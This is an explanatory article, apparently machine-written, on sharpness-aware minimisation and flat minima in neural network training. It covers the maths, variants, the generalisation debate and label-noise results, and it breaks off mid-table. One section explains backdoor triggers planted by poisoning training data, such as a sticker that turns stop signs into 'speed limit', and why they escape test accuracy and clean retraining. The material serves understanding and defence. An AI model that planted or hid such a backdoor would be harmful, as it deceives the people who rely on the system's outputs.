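# Sharpness penalties in training and their effect on memorisation, shortcuts and triggers

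## What is sharpness, and how is it penalised in training?

A sharpness penalty changes a neural network's training to favour solutions that keep working when the network's internal numbers shift slightly. Many settings of those numbers fit the same training data equally well. Researchers call a solution sharp if a tiny shift ruins the fit, and flat if it doesn't. The best-known penalty is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced to reduce errors on new data.

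Researchers have since hoped that a flat solution might also avoid fitting wrong labels, memorising odd training examples, or depending on a misleading feature or a hidden pattern that somebody planted in the training data. These hopes are separate, because a network can make fewer errors on a test set without memorising any less, and it can memorise less while still keeping an unwanted association.

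### Loss and curvature

A network computes its output from an input and a long list of numbers called weights. The loss L(w) measures how badly the network with weights w does, on average, over the training examples. Training lowers the loss step by step. The gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and each step moves the weights a short way against the gradient: w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the learning rate. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples. This is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

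The slope of the loss is zero in every direction at any minimum, so we need curvature to distinguish a sharp minimum from a flat one. Curvature is the second derivative of the loss along a direction, which measures how fast the slope changes as the weights move that way. The Hessian matrix H contains all the second derivatives. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. Moving the weights a short distance ρ from a minimum, along an eigenvector with curvature h, raises the loss by about ½hρ².

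Most directions are nearly flat. Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, computed the eigenvalues for a small network of about 47,000 weights that classified handwritten digits. About 94% were smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude, while the largest was almost 40. So a "sharp minimum" usually means one that is steep in a few directions out of very many.

There are four usual ways to put a number on this:

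- the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in the steepest direction;
- the trace of H, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues;
- the worst-case rise, which is the largest value of L(w + ε) − L(w) over all moves ε no longer than a chosen radius ρ;
- the average rise, which is the same difference averaged over random moves of length ρ.

Sharpness on its own normally means the worst-case rise in loss, which is how *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) defines it. For a radius of ρ = 0.05, the worst-case rise is ½ × 100 × 0.05² = 0.125 at a minimum whose top curvature is 100, and 0.005 at one whose top curvature is 4.

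The average rise can be much smaller than the worst one, because random moves usually go only a short way along the steep direction. In a network of 1,000 weights with curvature 100 in one direction and none in the others, the average rise at the same radius is 0.000125. The measures can rank two minima differently. A minimum with curvature 10 in only one direction has a larger top eigenvalue than a minimum with curvature 4 in each of four directions (10 against 4), but a smaller trace (10 against 16). A claim that a method finds "flatter" minima is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

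### How SAM works

SAM replaces the ordinary aim of training, a low L(w), with a low loss at the worst point nearby:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

Here ‖ε‖ is the length of the move and ρ is the perturbation radius. Adding and subtracting L(w) splits the bracket into the ordinary loss plus the worst-case rise, so the objective penalises sharpness without a separate term. Foret and colleagues motivated the objective with a theorem that bounds the loss on unseen data by this worst nearby loss plus a term that grows with the size of the weights.

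Finding the true worst point would take a search of its own at every training step. SAM avoids the search by treating the loss as a straight slope within the small radius: L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ε·∇L(w). Among all moves of a given length, the one that climbs a straight slope fastest points along the gradient. Hence the approximate worst move is

ε̂ = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖,

which is the gradient rescaled to length ρ. The next task is to lower L(w + ε̂) by changing w. Since ε̂ itself depends on w, the exact derivative contains an extra term that involves the Hessian. Foret and colleagues drop that term (when they kept it in a trial, performance got worse, which surprised them). What remains is a second gradient, computed at the perturbed weights and applied to the original ones:

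w ← w − η ∇L(w + ε̂).

The move to w + ε̂ is only a probe. SAM climbs, reads the slope there, returns to w and steps down.

For example, the loss 5a² + 0.5b², with two weights a and b, has curvature 10 along a and 1 along b. At the point (0.1, 1) the gradient is (10a, b) = (1, 1), so ordinary gradient descent takes equal steps in both directions. With ρ = 0.05, SAM first moves each weight up by 0.05/√2 ≈ 0.035, to about (0.135, 1.035). The gradient there is about (1.35, 1.035), so SAM's step is about 35% larger than gradient descent's along a, the sharp direction, and 3.5% larger along b, the flat one.

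This bowl has only one minimum, so SAM cannot lead to a flatter one. Its bias towards flatness appears in a valley whose curvature varies along the floor. To first order in ρ, SAM's second gradient is the gradient of L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖, the loss plus a penalty on steepness. Just off the floor, the steepness is roughly the curvature times the distance from the floor. If the weights keep jittering around the floor, drifting to a wider stretch of the valley can therefore reduce the penalty, even though the loss along the floor is constant.

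That sketch doesn't show which kind of sharpness SAM reduces. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) proves that SAM with the gradient of the whole training set lowers the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, provided ρ and η are small and the minima form a connected surface. Exactly minimising the loss at the uphill point w + ε̂ would instead favour minima with a small *smallest* non-zero eigenvalue, which isn't useful. Dropping the Hessian term makes the gradient gradually turn until it lines up with the direction of greatest curvature. The two approximations in the derivation each lead to a wrong local conclusion, but together they give the intended result.

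Measured curvature is lower with SAM. Foret and colleagues trained a wide residual network, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The top eigenvalue was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. By the ½hρ² formula, the largest rise in loss within a distance of 0.05 would fall from 0.03 to about 0.001.

The straight-slope approximation is often poor, however. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared its single uphill step with a 100-step search, which in one case found a worst-case rise ten times as large. Yet training with ten uphill steps instead of one did not noticeably improve test error; on CIFAR-10 it mainly shifted the best radius from 0.1 to 0.05. Since the extra steps solve SAM's stated problem more accurately, this result is a first reason to doubt that the problem fully explains why SAM works.

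### One perturbation for how many examples?

The derivation used the loss over the whole training set, but ordinary SAM saves computation by calculating both gradients on the current batch. This also makes a substantial difference to test error. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes), perturbations from batches of 128 examples clearly reduced test error, while perturbations from the whole training set hardly reduced it.

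One can go further and split the batch into groups of m examples. Each group gets its own perturbation and its own second gradient, and the average of those gradients updates the weights. With m = 1 this is per-example SAM: for example i, with loss ℓᵢ,

ε̂ᵢ = ρ ∇ℓᵢ(w) / ‖∇ℓᵢ(w)‖,

and the update averages ∇ℓᵢ(w + ε̂ᵢ) over the batch. Suppose that two examples pull a weight in opposite directions, with gradients +3 and −3. Their average is zero and gives batch-level SAM no direction in which to perturb. Per-example SAM moves the weight by +ρ for one example and by −ρ for the other, so it registers how steep each loss is even though the slopes cancel.

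Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, turn this into a formula. For a simplified SAM that skips the division by the gradient's length, they show that training approximately follows the slope of

L(w) + (ρ/2)‖∇L(w)‖² + (ρ/2m) tr V(w),

where V is the covariance of the individual examples' gradients and tr V its trace, a measure of how much the examples disagree. A perturbation from the whole training set leaves out the last term altogether. Going from m = 128 to m = 1 makes it 128 times as strong. Near a minimum of the usual classification loss, V is close to the Hessian, so the term acts as a penalty on the trace. Wen and colleagues reach a similar place by another route: they prove that SAM with a batch size of one lowers the trace rather than the top eigenvalue.

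Experiments support giving the disagreement term the main role. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, split each batch's gradient into a part along the whole-dataset gradient and a remainder specific to the batch. Perturbing only along the whole-dataset part gave lower test accuracy than SAM, and on several datasets lower than using no perturbation. Perturbing only along the batch-specific remainder matched or beat ordinary SAM. Most of the benefit disappeared when they took the perturbation from a different random batch, so the perturbation has to be computed on the same examples as the step that follows it.

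Smaller groups take more time because the separate perturbations no longer fit into one parallel computation. An exception is training spread over several processors, where each can compute a perturbation from only its own share of the batch. This also saves some communication between them.

Papers use the name "1-SAM" in two ways. In *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024), Baek and colleagues use it for SAM with a separate perturbation for each example in a larger batch, while Wen and colleagues use it for SAM with a batch of one example. Some other papers use m for the number of groups instead of their size.

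### Adaptive SAM

Another weakness of a fixed radius is that rescaling the weights can change the measured sharpness even when the network still computes the same function. For example, a network might multiply its input by one weight u and then by another weight v, with a loss of (uv − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) compute the same function and both have zero loss, but the top curvature is 4 at (1, 1) and about 18.2 at (3, 1/3). The worst-case rise in loss would therefore make the second setting look more than four times as sharp as the first.

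*ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) removes this dependence by measuring each move relative to the size of the weight. Its method, adaptive SAM, uses the constraint ‖ε/|w|‖ ≤ ρ, dividing weight by weight, so a weight of 3 may move nine times as far as a weight of 1/3. The search region becomes an ellipsoid instead of a ball. In the example, if the moves are fractions p and q of the two weights, the perturbed loss is ((1 + p)(1 + q) − 1)² at both settings, so adaptive sharpness is the same. *SAMSON* (2022), a paper on a further variant, gives the approximate worst move as ρ w²∇L(w) / ‖w∇L(w)‖, again calculated weight by weight. The remaining steps are the same as in ordinary SAM. Researchers have also used adaptive SAM in attempts to remove planted triggers.

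### Other ways to reach flat minima

The charge for steepness that appeared in SAM's first-order form can also go into the objective openly. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, minimise L(w) + λ‖∇L(w)‖. The gradient of the added term involves the Hessian, which they estimate from the difference between two ordinary gradients a small distance r apart. The resulting step uses the mixture

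(1 − α)∇L(w) + α∇L(w + r∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖), with α = λ/r.

Setting α = 1 gives exactly SAM, which ties the strength of the penalty to the length of the probe. The more general form lets one choose them separately.

Chaudhari and colleagues' Entropy-SGD, which is older than SAM, scores a point in weight space by how much low-loss volume surrounds it, so an isolated low point scores poorly. It maximises the logarithm of the integral of exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2)‖w − w′‖²) over all weights w′, where a larger γ concentrates the integral closer to w. For a one-dimensional bowl with curvature h, the integral at the bottom is proportional to 1/√(h + γ). With γ = 1, the integral is therefore about 4.5 times as large for a bowl of curvature 4 as for an equally deep one of curvature 100. The algorithm estimates the gradient of the score with an inner loop of 5 to 20 noisy gradient steps around the current weights,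 then moves the weights towards the average position in that loop.

Weight averaging can lead to flatter minima without a penalty. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018), Izmailov and colleagues proposed stochastic weight averaging, which trains a network as usual and then uses the average of its weights from several points in training as the final weights. They report broader minima with almost no extra computation. Averaging goes back to work by Polyak and Ruppert around 1990, according to *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025). In the usual versions, the average does not influence the training steps, so the flatness comes from where the average lies, and there is no radius to set.

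### What SAM costs, and the cheaper variants

Each SAM step needs two gradient computations where SGD needs one, and they must run one after the other because the perturbed point depends on the gradient at the original point. This roughly doubles training time. A fair comparison has to account for the difference, so Foret and colleagues let their runs without SAM make twice as many passes through the data.

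Using a random perturbation would avoid computing the first gradient, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found only a marginal gain from it. Other ways of reducing computation keep some information about the uphill direction. *SAMPa* (Xie, Pethick and Cevher, 2024) describes most of the variants below, and the sparse variant comes from *Systematic Investigation of Sparse Perturbed Sharpness-Aware Minimization Optimizer* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2023).

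| Variant | What it changes | What it saves, and at what price |
|---|---|---|
| LookSAM | Computes the uphill direction only periodically and reuses it in between | Many of the extra gradients; the direction goes stale |
| AE-SAM | Uses SAM only where a large gradient signals a sharp region | The extra gradient on all other steps |
| ESAM | Perturbs a random part of the weights and can select a part of the batch | Some of the computation within a step |
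| Sparse SAM | Perturbs about half the weights | Part of a gradient pass, if the hardware can exploit the gaps |
| SAF | Estimates sharpness from how the loss changed during training | The whole extra gradient; needs memory for past outputs |
| MESA | Also uses the training history instead of an uphill step | The whole extra gradient; needs another forward pass |
| SAMPa | Takes the uphill direction from an auxiliary point, so that both gradients can run at once | Up to half the time, but no computation; needs a second processor |

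*Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) reduces the computation needed for the gradient-norm penalty by applying it to only a few chosen layers.

Published accuracies don't settle whether the variants of SAM that need less computation keep its benefit. In Xie and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, LookSAM reached 91.42% and SAM reached 94.26%, while the other variants they tested came within half a point of SAM. But SGD with twice as many passes reached 94.20% on the same network. Because SAM's advantage over this longer SGD run was so small, the comparison shows a lot about the variants' speed but little about how much of SAM's benefit they lose by computing less. It did not cover memorisation or planted triggers.

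### Memorisation, shortcuts and triggers

The *memorisation score* of a training example is the probability that a network gets the example right when it was in the training set, minus the probability when it was not. If networks trained on a certain photograph classify it correctly 95% of the time, and otherwise identical networks trained without it do so 15% of the time, the score is 0.8.

An example can get a high score because it is mislabelled or because it is rare. If a photograph of an ordinary tabby is labelled "dog", no network would give that answer without having seen the example. A photograph of a hairless cat labelled "cat", among thousands of furry ones, is a *rare example*. Its label is right, but little else in the data would lead a network to it. Forgetting the tabby's label only helps, while forgetting the hairless cat may reduce accuracy on other hairless cats.

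A *shortcut*, or spurious feature, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations that matter. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a network may learn to use grass to predict the label "cow", and then misclassify a cow on a beach.

A *trigger* is a specific input pattern that switches a network to an unwanted output. An attacker might put a small yellow sticker on some photographs of stop signs and change their labels to "speed limit". A network that learns the connection has a backdoor, meaning it classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but misclassifies those with the sticker. The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that produce the unwanted output. If the network classifies 970 of 1,000 stop signs with the sticker as "speed limit", the rate is 97%.

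Removing one of these need not remove another, because they rest on different evidence in the data. A network trained without one particular photograph of a cow on grass will still classify it correctly, since thousands of similar ones remain. That photograph's memorisation score is therefore near zero, even if the network relies entirely on the grass. A penalty that lowered every memorisation score could leave this shortcut unchanged. It might even strengthen the shortcut, because photographs of cows at the beach are rare, and a network that fails to learn them loses the training cases that contradict the grass rule.

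Trigger examples also have low memorisation scores if there are enough of them. If 500 stop signs carry the sticker and the wrong label, the other 499 are enough to teach the model the wrong answer for any one of them, so each has a low score even though the attack success rate is close to 100%. Test accuracy will not reveal the backdoor either, as long as no test image carries the sticker. Ordinary photographs sometimes show a cow away from grass, but clean data (training data without trigger examples) contain no stop sign with a yellow sticker and the correct label, so further training on them can leave the model's response to the sticker unchanged.

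## Do flatter minima generalise better?

A network generalises well if it performs well on data it did not train on. Its *generalisation gap* is its accuracy on the training data minus its accuracy on test data. Long before SAM, researchers argued that networks at flat minima have smaller gaps. Others have disputed this claim for almost as long as modern deep networks have existed.

### The case for flatness

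Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber made the original argument in *Flat Minima* (1997). According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017), which goes on to dispute the idea, they defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. Their argument is based on how much information it takes to describe a network. If the loss barely changes when a weight moves, that weight can be rounded coarsely. Suppose we let the loss rise by 0.005. By the ½hρ² formula, a weight with curvature 100 must be right to within 0.01, but a weight with curvature 1 only to within 0.1, which saves about 3.3 bits. A flat network therefore has a shorter description, and the minimum description length principle (a formal version of Occam's razor) favours the shortest description that fits the data.

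Another, simpler intuition for why flatter minima might generalise better is that the loss on new data has its minimum in a slightly different place from the loss on the training data. If the surface shifts by 0.1 along one direction, the loss at the trained weights rises by 0.5 if the curvature in that direction is 100, but by only 0.005 if the curvature is 1.

Experimental support grew from 2016, when Keskar and colleagues studied why networks trained with large batches do worse on test data. They found that the drop in performance was associated with sharper minima, as Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) recount in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. In 2019 Jiang and colleagues compared 40 measures of network complexity on many small image classifiers with varied training settings, and a measure based on sharpness had the highest correlation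 with generalisation. Dziugaite and colleagues objected in 2020 that the protocol could hide cases in which a measure fails.

SAM then turned the correlation into a training method, and test errors fell. Foret and colleagues report the following error rates:

| Network and dataset | Without SAM | With SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-100 | 16.1% | 12.8% |
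| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop, CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.4% |

ImageNet is a much larger photograph collection than CIFAR. SAM added little to the network in the third row, which already had heavy protection against overfitting. SAM also let training run longer without harm. When training on ImageNet was extended from 200 to 400 passes, the error of a 101-layer network rose from 20.9% to 22.3% without SAM and fell from 19.4% to 19.0% with it. SAM's results on language tasks are weaker.

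These gains are good evidence that SAM works, but weaker evidence that flatness is the reason. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that perturbing along the gradient of the whole training set hardly helps, although that version is closest to the theorem behind the method. The theorem doesn't settle much either, because sharpness appears in an upper limit on test loss, and a quantity can appear in such a limit without predicting the loss itself. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of the VC dimension, a classical measure of how many labellings a family of models can fit. It appears in similar limits, yet typically correlates with generalisation in the wrong direction.

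### The rescaling objection

As the example for adaptive SAM showed, rescaling the weights can change the curvature without changing what the network computes. In the same kind of two-weight network, with weights a and b and the loss ½(ab − 1)², every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum with top curvature a² + b². This curvature is 2 at (1, 1) but 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

Dinh and colleagues showed that ordinary networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones, can compute the same function at minima of different sharpness. Multiplying one layer by a positive α and dividing the next by α leaves the function unchanged, but divides the curvatures within the first layer by α² and multiplies those within the second by α². Any minimum whose Hessian isn't zero therefore has equivalents with an arbitrarily large top curvature.

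Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's own definition fails in the opposite way. In the two-weight example, the low-loss region is a strip along the curve ab = 1. The strip gets thinner as a grows, but each tenfold increase in a adds the same area, so the total area is infinite. All the minima on the curve share this region, so the definition counts them as equally flat.

However, rescaling can't make a minimum arbitrarily flat by the curvature measure. In the example, a² + b² is never below 2 when ab = 1. With L weights multiplied together, the lowest possible top curvature is L. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) proves a similar lower limit, which grows in proportion to depth, for networks whose layers are matrices. So a deep network can look sharper than a shallow one just because it has more layers.

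The objection refutes the claim that sharp minima generalise badly, and it makes raw curvature a poor basis for comparing two networks. It doesn't show that training ever reaches weights as lopsided as (10, 0.1), and it leaves open whether flat minima generalise well.

### What adaptive measures repair

Adaptive sharpness removes this dependence on scale. In terms of curvature, it multiplies the second derivative along each weight by the square of that weight, and the mixed term by ab. The top curvature is then 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Andriushchenko and colleagues checked that the same correction covers the main rescalings in modern image networks, including transformers, although it holds only approximately for one common type of unit in transformers.

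Even with the rescaling problem out of the way, sharpness mostly failed to predict test error. One of their tests used 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, which differed in data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and in other protections against overfitting. They computed the rank correlation between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error, which is 1 if both put the networks in the same order and −1 if one order reverses the other. The correlation was close to zero or negative.

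They also fine-tuned pretrained image and language models. Across these settings, sharpness tended to correlate with training choices such as the learning rate, which could be positively or negatively correlated with generalisation depending on the setting. In several cases, sharper networks did consistently better on images that differed in kind from the training images, the opposite of what we would expect if flatness meant robustness.

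The test compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, so they all lay on the same loss surface. This made it a more lenient test of sharpness than those in earlier studies.

### Confidence lowers curvature

One problem is that a classifier's loss can become flatter just because the classifier grows more confident in answers it already gets right. For logistic loss, the usual loss for two-class problems, let z be the network's score for the correct class and p the probability it assigns to that class. The second derivative of the loss with respect to z is p(1 − p). The curvature in weight space has a main term, equal to p(1 − p) times the squared slope of z with respect to the weights, and a second term proportional to 1 − p. Both p(1 − p) and 1 − p approach zero as p approaches 1.

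The factor p(1 − p) is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. A model with a single weight w and an input of 1 gives these probabilities at w = 2.2 and w = 6.9. Both models predict the same class, but the second has about a ninetieth of the curvature.

Adaptive sharpness reduces this effect without removing it. Multiplying the curvature by w² gives 0.43 for the first model and 0.048 for the second, so the more confident model still looks nine times as flat. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that even in a linear model with no training errors, adaptive sharpness keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow. Dividing the network's scores by their spread before computing the loss removes the effect of scaling them up. Sharpness correlated poorly with test error on ImageNet whether or not they included this step, so confidence cannot fully explain their negative result.

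### The flattest network may only memorise

Even if some sharp networks generalise, the flattest ones might always do so. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) tested this weaker claim in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, using networks small enough for proofs. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. The loss is the squared error, which penalises overshooting, so a network can't flatten it by making its outputs larger.

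They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. For a network that fits the training data exactly, the trace depends only on how strongly its output on each training example responds to changes in the weights. They prove a lower bound on this response for a two-layer ReLU network whose first layer has a bias, a constant added to each unit's input. With d = 30, the bound gives a minimum trace of about 22.3, which two very different networks both reach.

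One of the flattest networks has a separate unit for each training example. Every input is a corner of a 30-dimensional cube, and a plane can cut off one corner from all the others. Each unit's bias positions its plane so that the unit responds only to its own example. This network gives the right answer on all its training examples and outputs zero for every other input. With 100 training examples out of roughly a billion possible inputs, it has learned practically nothing, yet no network of this kind that fits the data is flatter.

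The other network has four active units, one for each combination of the first two numbers, and it answers correctly on every possible input. The two networks have the same trace because each training example activates exactly one unit in each. The trace does not depend on whether that unit responds to a single example or a quarter of them.

Small changes to the architecture changed the result. In the table below, normalisation means rescaling the units' activity to a standard size. Batch normalisation does this for each unit across the training examples, and layer normalisation does it for each example across the units. Wen and colleagues used simplified forms of both and ran SAM with a batch size of one.

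| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM's solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Without bias | Yes, with enough examples | Yes |
| With bias | No | No |
| With batch normalisation | Yes, under a condition on the training set | Yes |
| With layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In the second row, flatness hurt generalisation. SAM reached a much flatter minimum than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but it did much worse on new inputs, and its test performance deteriorated further late in training. In the fourth row, some of the flattest solutions also only memorise, but SAM found one that generalises almost perfectly, so something other than low sharpness must have led it there. These results come from toy networks on an artificial task, so we can't tell from them how often a large network falls into the memorising case.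 They do rule out a general theory in which flatness alone guarantees generalisation.

### Sharpness and the function being learned

Flatness may not determine how well a network generalises. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) proposes that sharpness reflects the function the network has learned, especially how tightly the boundary between classes has to fit.

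In one experiment, small networks separated 100 points lying on two circles, one inside the other. Random labels made the fitted minima much sharper and the boundary more ragged, which agrees with the known link between sharpness and memorisation. The researchers then kept the correct labels and moved the circles closer together. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. A sharp minimum can therefore come from memorised noise or from a real boundary that runs through a narrow gap. Random labels increased sharpness far more than narrowing the gap did, so the results still support the link to memorisation.

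A repeat of the random-label experiment on CIFAR-10 raised the share of randomised labels from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. Every network reached 100% accuracy on the labels it trained on. One sharpness measure, the Fisher–Rao norm, rose from 0.03 with no random labels to 108 at 20% and 283 at 100%. Another measure, relative flatness, rose only from 33.7 to 47.1; despite its name, larger values mean a sharper minimum. The average change in loss under small random changes to the weights peaked at 60% random labels and then fell.

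In this experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues measured sharpness on the original, correct labels, but a network that has fitted random labels is not at a minimum of the loss on the correct ones. The gradient there can be large, and they compute the Fisher–Rao norm from the gradient. The huge increase may therefore reflect the conflict between the two sets of labels more than the shape of the minimum that training reached. The experiment with the circles supports their view better.

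Their larger experiments concern methods that improve generalisation. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 ten times per method, with matching starting weights and data order:

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Relative flatness (larger = sharper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 72.0% | 0.186 | 35 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.108 | 75 |
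| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 0.077 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 0.014 | 4,971 |

Calibration error is the gap between how confident a network is and how often it is right. The ordinary network was the flattest, but also the least accurate and the worst calibrated. Even SAM raised the measured sharpness. By contrast, Foret and colleagues found that SAM lowered the top curvature, but they used different measures, networks and training settings. The effect also varies with the dataset. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, SAM alone improved accuracy and left the network slightly flatter.

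Differences in confidence probably explain part of this table. The training accuracies, calculated from the reported test accuracies and gaps, show that the augmented networks hadn't fully fitted the training images. They were presumably less certain about those images, which raises measures built from the loss. The ordinary network's poor calibration suggests that it was more certain, which would lower them. None of the three measures removes the effect of confidence, so the experiments can't distinguish a more intricate function from a less confident one.

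The researchers also varied SAM's perturbation radius, ρ. Test accuracy was highest, at 83.5%, with ρ = 0.25, where relative flatness was about 4,900. Doubling the radius reduced accuracy to 62.9%, below that of ordinary training, although the network was still far sharper than the ordinarily trained one. At ρ = 0.0025, the network was flatter than the ordinarily trained one and slightly more accurate, so high accuracy did not correspond to any one level of sharpness.

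### More data leads to minima that once looked sharp

Training on more data is the best-established way to improve generalisation, and here too the network that generalises better is at the sharper minimum. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) compares a network trained on a large dataset with one trained on only a small part of it. The first network also fits the small part, so both are minima of the same loss and their sharpness can be compared.

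One experiment compared a network trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with a network trained on 60 of those digits. Each network's weights were moved in 500 random directions until the loss on the 60 digits exceeded 0.1, and the distances were used to estimate the volume of the low-loss region. The directions were scaled to the size of the weights to limit the rescaling problem. The network trained on 60 digits had the larger region, and its weights could also be moved further on average. It classified 67.5% of the test digits correctly, while the network trained on all 60,000, whose region was much smaller, classified 97.7% correctly.

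Fan and colleagues explain this by how the loss landscape changes as data is added. Training tends to end in large low-loss regions because they are easier to reach. New examples rule out some of the weights that fitted the old ones, so these regions shrink, and those that suit only the old examples soon disappear. A region that generalises well shrinks more slowly and becomes the largest one left. It already existed with 60 training digits, but was too small relative to the others for training to end there. In their MNIST networks, the largest distance to the edge of the region fell by about a third for every tenfold increase in data.

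The pattern didn't always hold on two other tasks, a spiral-shaped classification problem and arithmetic with remainders, where training on larger datasets sometimes reached minima that weren't the largest available. The volume estimates are also rough, because in high dimensions they depend mostly on the few longest distances. A network with just 60 digits to fit may also simply have become very confident about each one, though this wasn't tested.

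### Where flatness still predicts test accuracy

The same experiments also provide evidence for flatness. When Fan and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and changed only the batch size, smaller batches led to larger low-loss regions and better test accuracy, in agreement with Keskar and colleagues. SAM also led to larger regions than ordinary training and gave modest gains. Adding wrongly labelled examples shrank the regions more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding about 3% was enough to have a noticeable effect.

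Flatness is most informative when two networks share an architecture and a training set and differ only in how the optimiser searched. Even then, flatter minima only tend to generalise better, as the memorising network with a bias shows. When networks differ in their amount of training data, augmentation or confidence, a flatter minimum is no reason to expect better test results. SAM also helped much less than extra data. With 60 training digits, it raised test accuracy from 67.5% to 67.8%, while ordinary training on the full dataset raised it by 30 points.

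## Does a sharpness penalty keep a network from fitting wrong labels?

SAM's largest reported gains come from training on data with many wrong labels, where it has added more than 40 points of test accuracy. With correct labels it usually adds a few points at most. Researchers create this label noise by randomly changing a chosen share of the training labels and leaving the test labels correct. A network that learns every training label has memorised the wrong ones, which usually lowers its test accuracy.

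Even a very noisy dataset can contain enough information to learn from. Suppose that 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes. Then 20% of the cat photographs carry the label "cat", while about 9% carry each of the other labels. The correct label is still the most common one, so a network can classify cats well if it learns this pattern and ignores the exceptions.

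### How large is the gain?

Foret and colleagues trained ResNet-32, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. Xie and colleagues later used a network also called ResNet-32, and Li and colleagues used ResNet-18, which has fewer but usually wider layers. The table gives the networks' test accuracies in per cent.

| Wrong labels | Foret and colleagues: SGD | SAM | Xie and colleagues: SGD | SAM | Li and colleagues: SGD | SAM |
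|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8 | 95.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 | 87.1 | 95.3 |
| 40% | 68.8 | 93.4 | 84.2 | 89.8 | – | – |
| 60% | 48.2 | 90.5 | 76.3 | 83.8 | 52.2 | 90.1 |
| 80% | 26.2 | 77.9 | 44.4 | 48.0 | 27.9 | 31.7 |

In the first of these studies, SAM did about as well as methods designed for wrong labels. At 60% noise, the best of those methods, MentorMix, had a published score of 91.3%. Foret and colleagues reached 91.8% by training a second network from scratch on the labels that the first SAM network predicted.

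At 60% noise, the gain from SAM is 42 points in the first study, 38 in the third and only 7.5 in the second, by Xie and colleagues. Architecture can't be the main reason for the difference, since the first two studies both used a ResNet-32 and got very different gains, while the third used a different network and got a gain close to the first. Most of the difference is in the SGD score, which is 76.3% in the second study and about 50% in the other two.

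Xie and colleagues took each network from the pass with the highest validation accuracy, which could be before SGD had fitted most of the wrong labels. The SGD scores near 50% in the other studies look like results from the end of training. Xie and colleagues also used label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the given label from 100% to 91% and raises the target for each other class to 1%. This weakens the pressure to fit a wrong label with full confidence.

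The studies differ in other ways too. Xie and colleagues' SAM network reached 94.4% with no wrong labels, which is less than Foret and colleagues' network reached with 20% of labels wrong. Li and colleagues gave SAM twice as much weight decay as SGD, which may account for some of their gap. We can't tell from these scores how much each choice contributed, but a gain of 40 points is clearly measured against a particular way of running SGD.

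### A narrow range of useful radii

SAM nearly collapsed at 80% noise in Li and colleagues' study, probably because of the perturbation radius, ρ. They kept ρ at 0.1, as at the other noise rates. Foret and colleagues had lowered it to 0.05 at 80% noise because training was more stable, and they reached 77.9%. Li and colleagues' own variant, which removes an estimate of the whole-dataset gradient from the perturbation, reached 59.4% with ρ = 0.1. Xie and colleagues lowered ρ to 0.01, where SAM was less than four points better than SGD.

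Foret and colleagues also published a search over radii for the two-stage version of SAM. These are the error rates on correctly labelled validation images at 60% noise:

| ρ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
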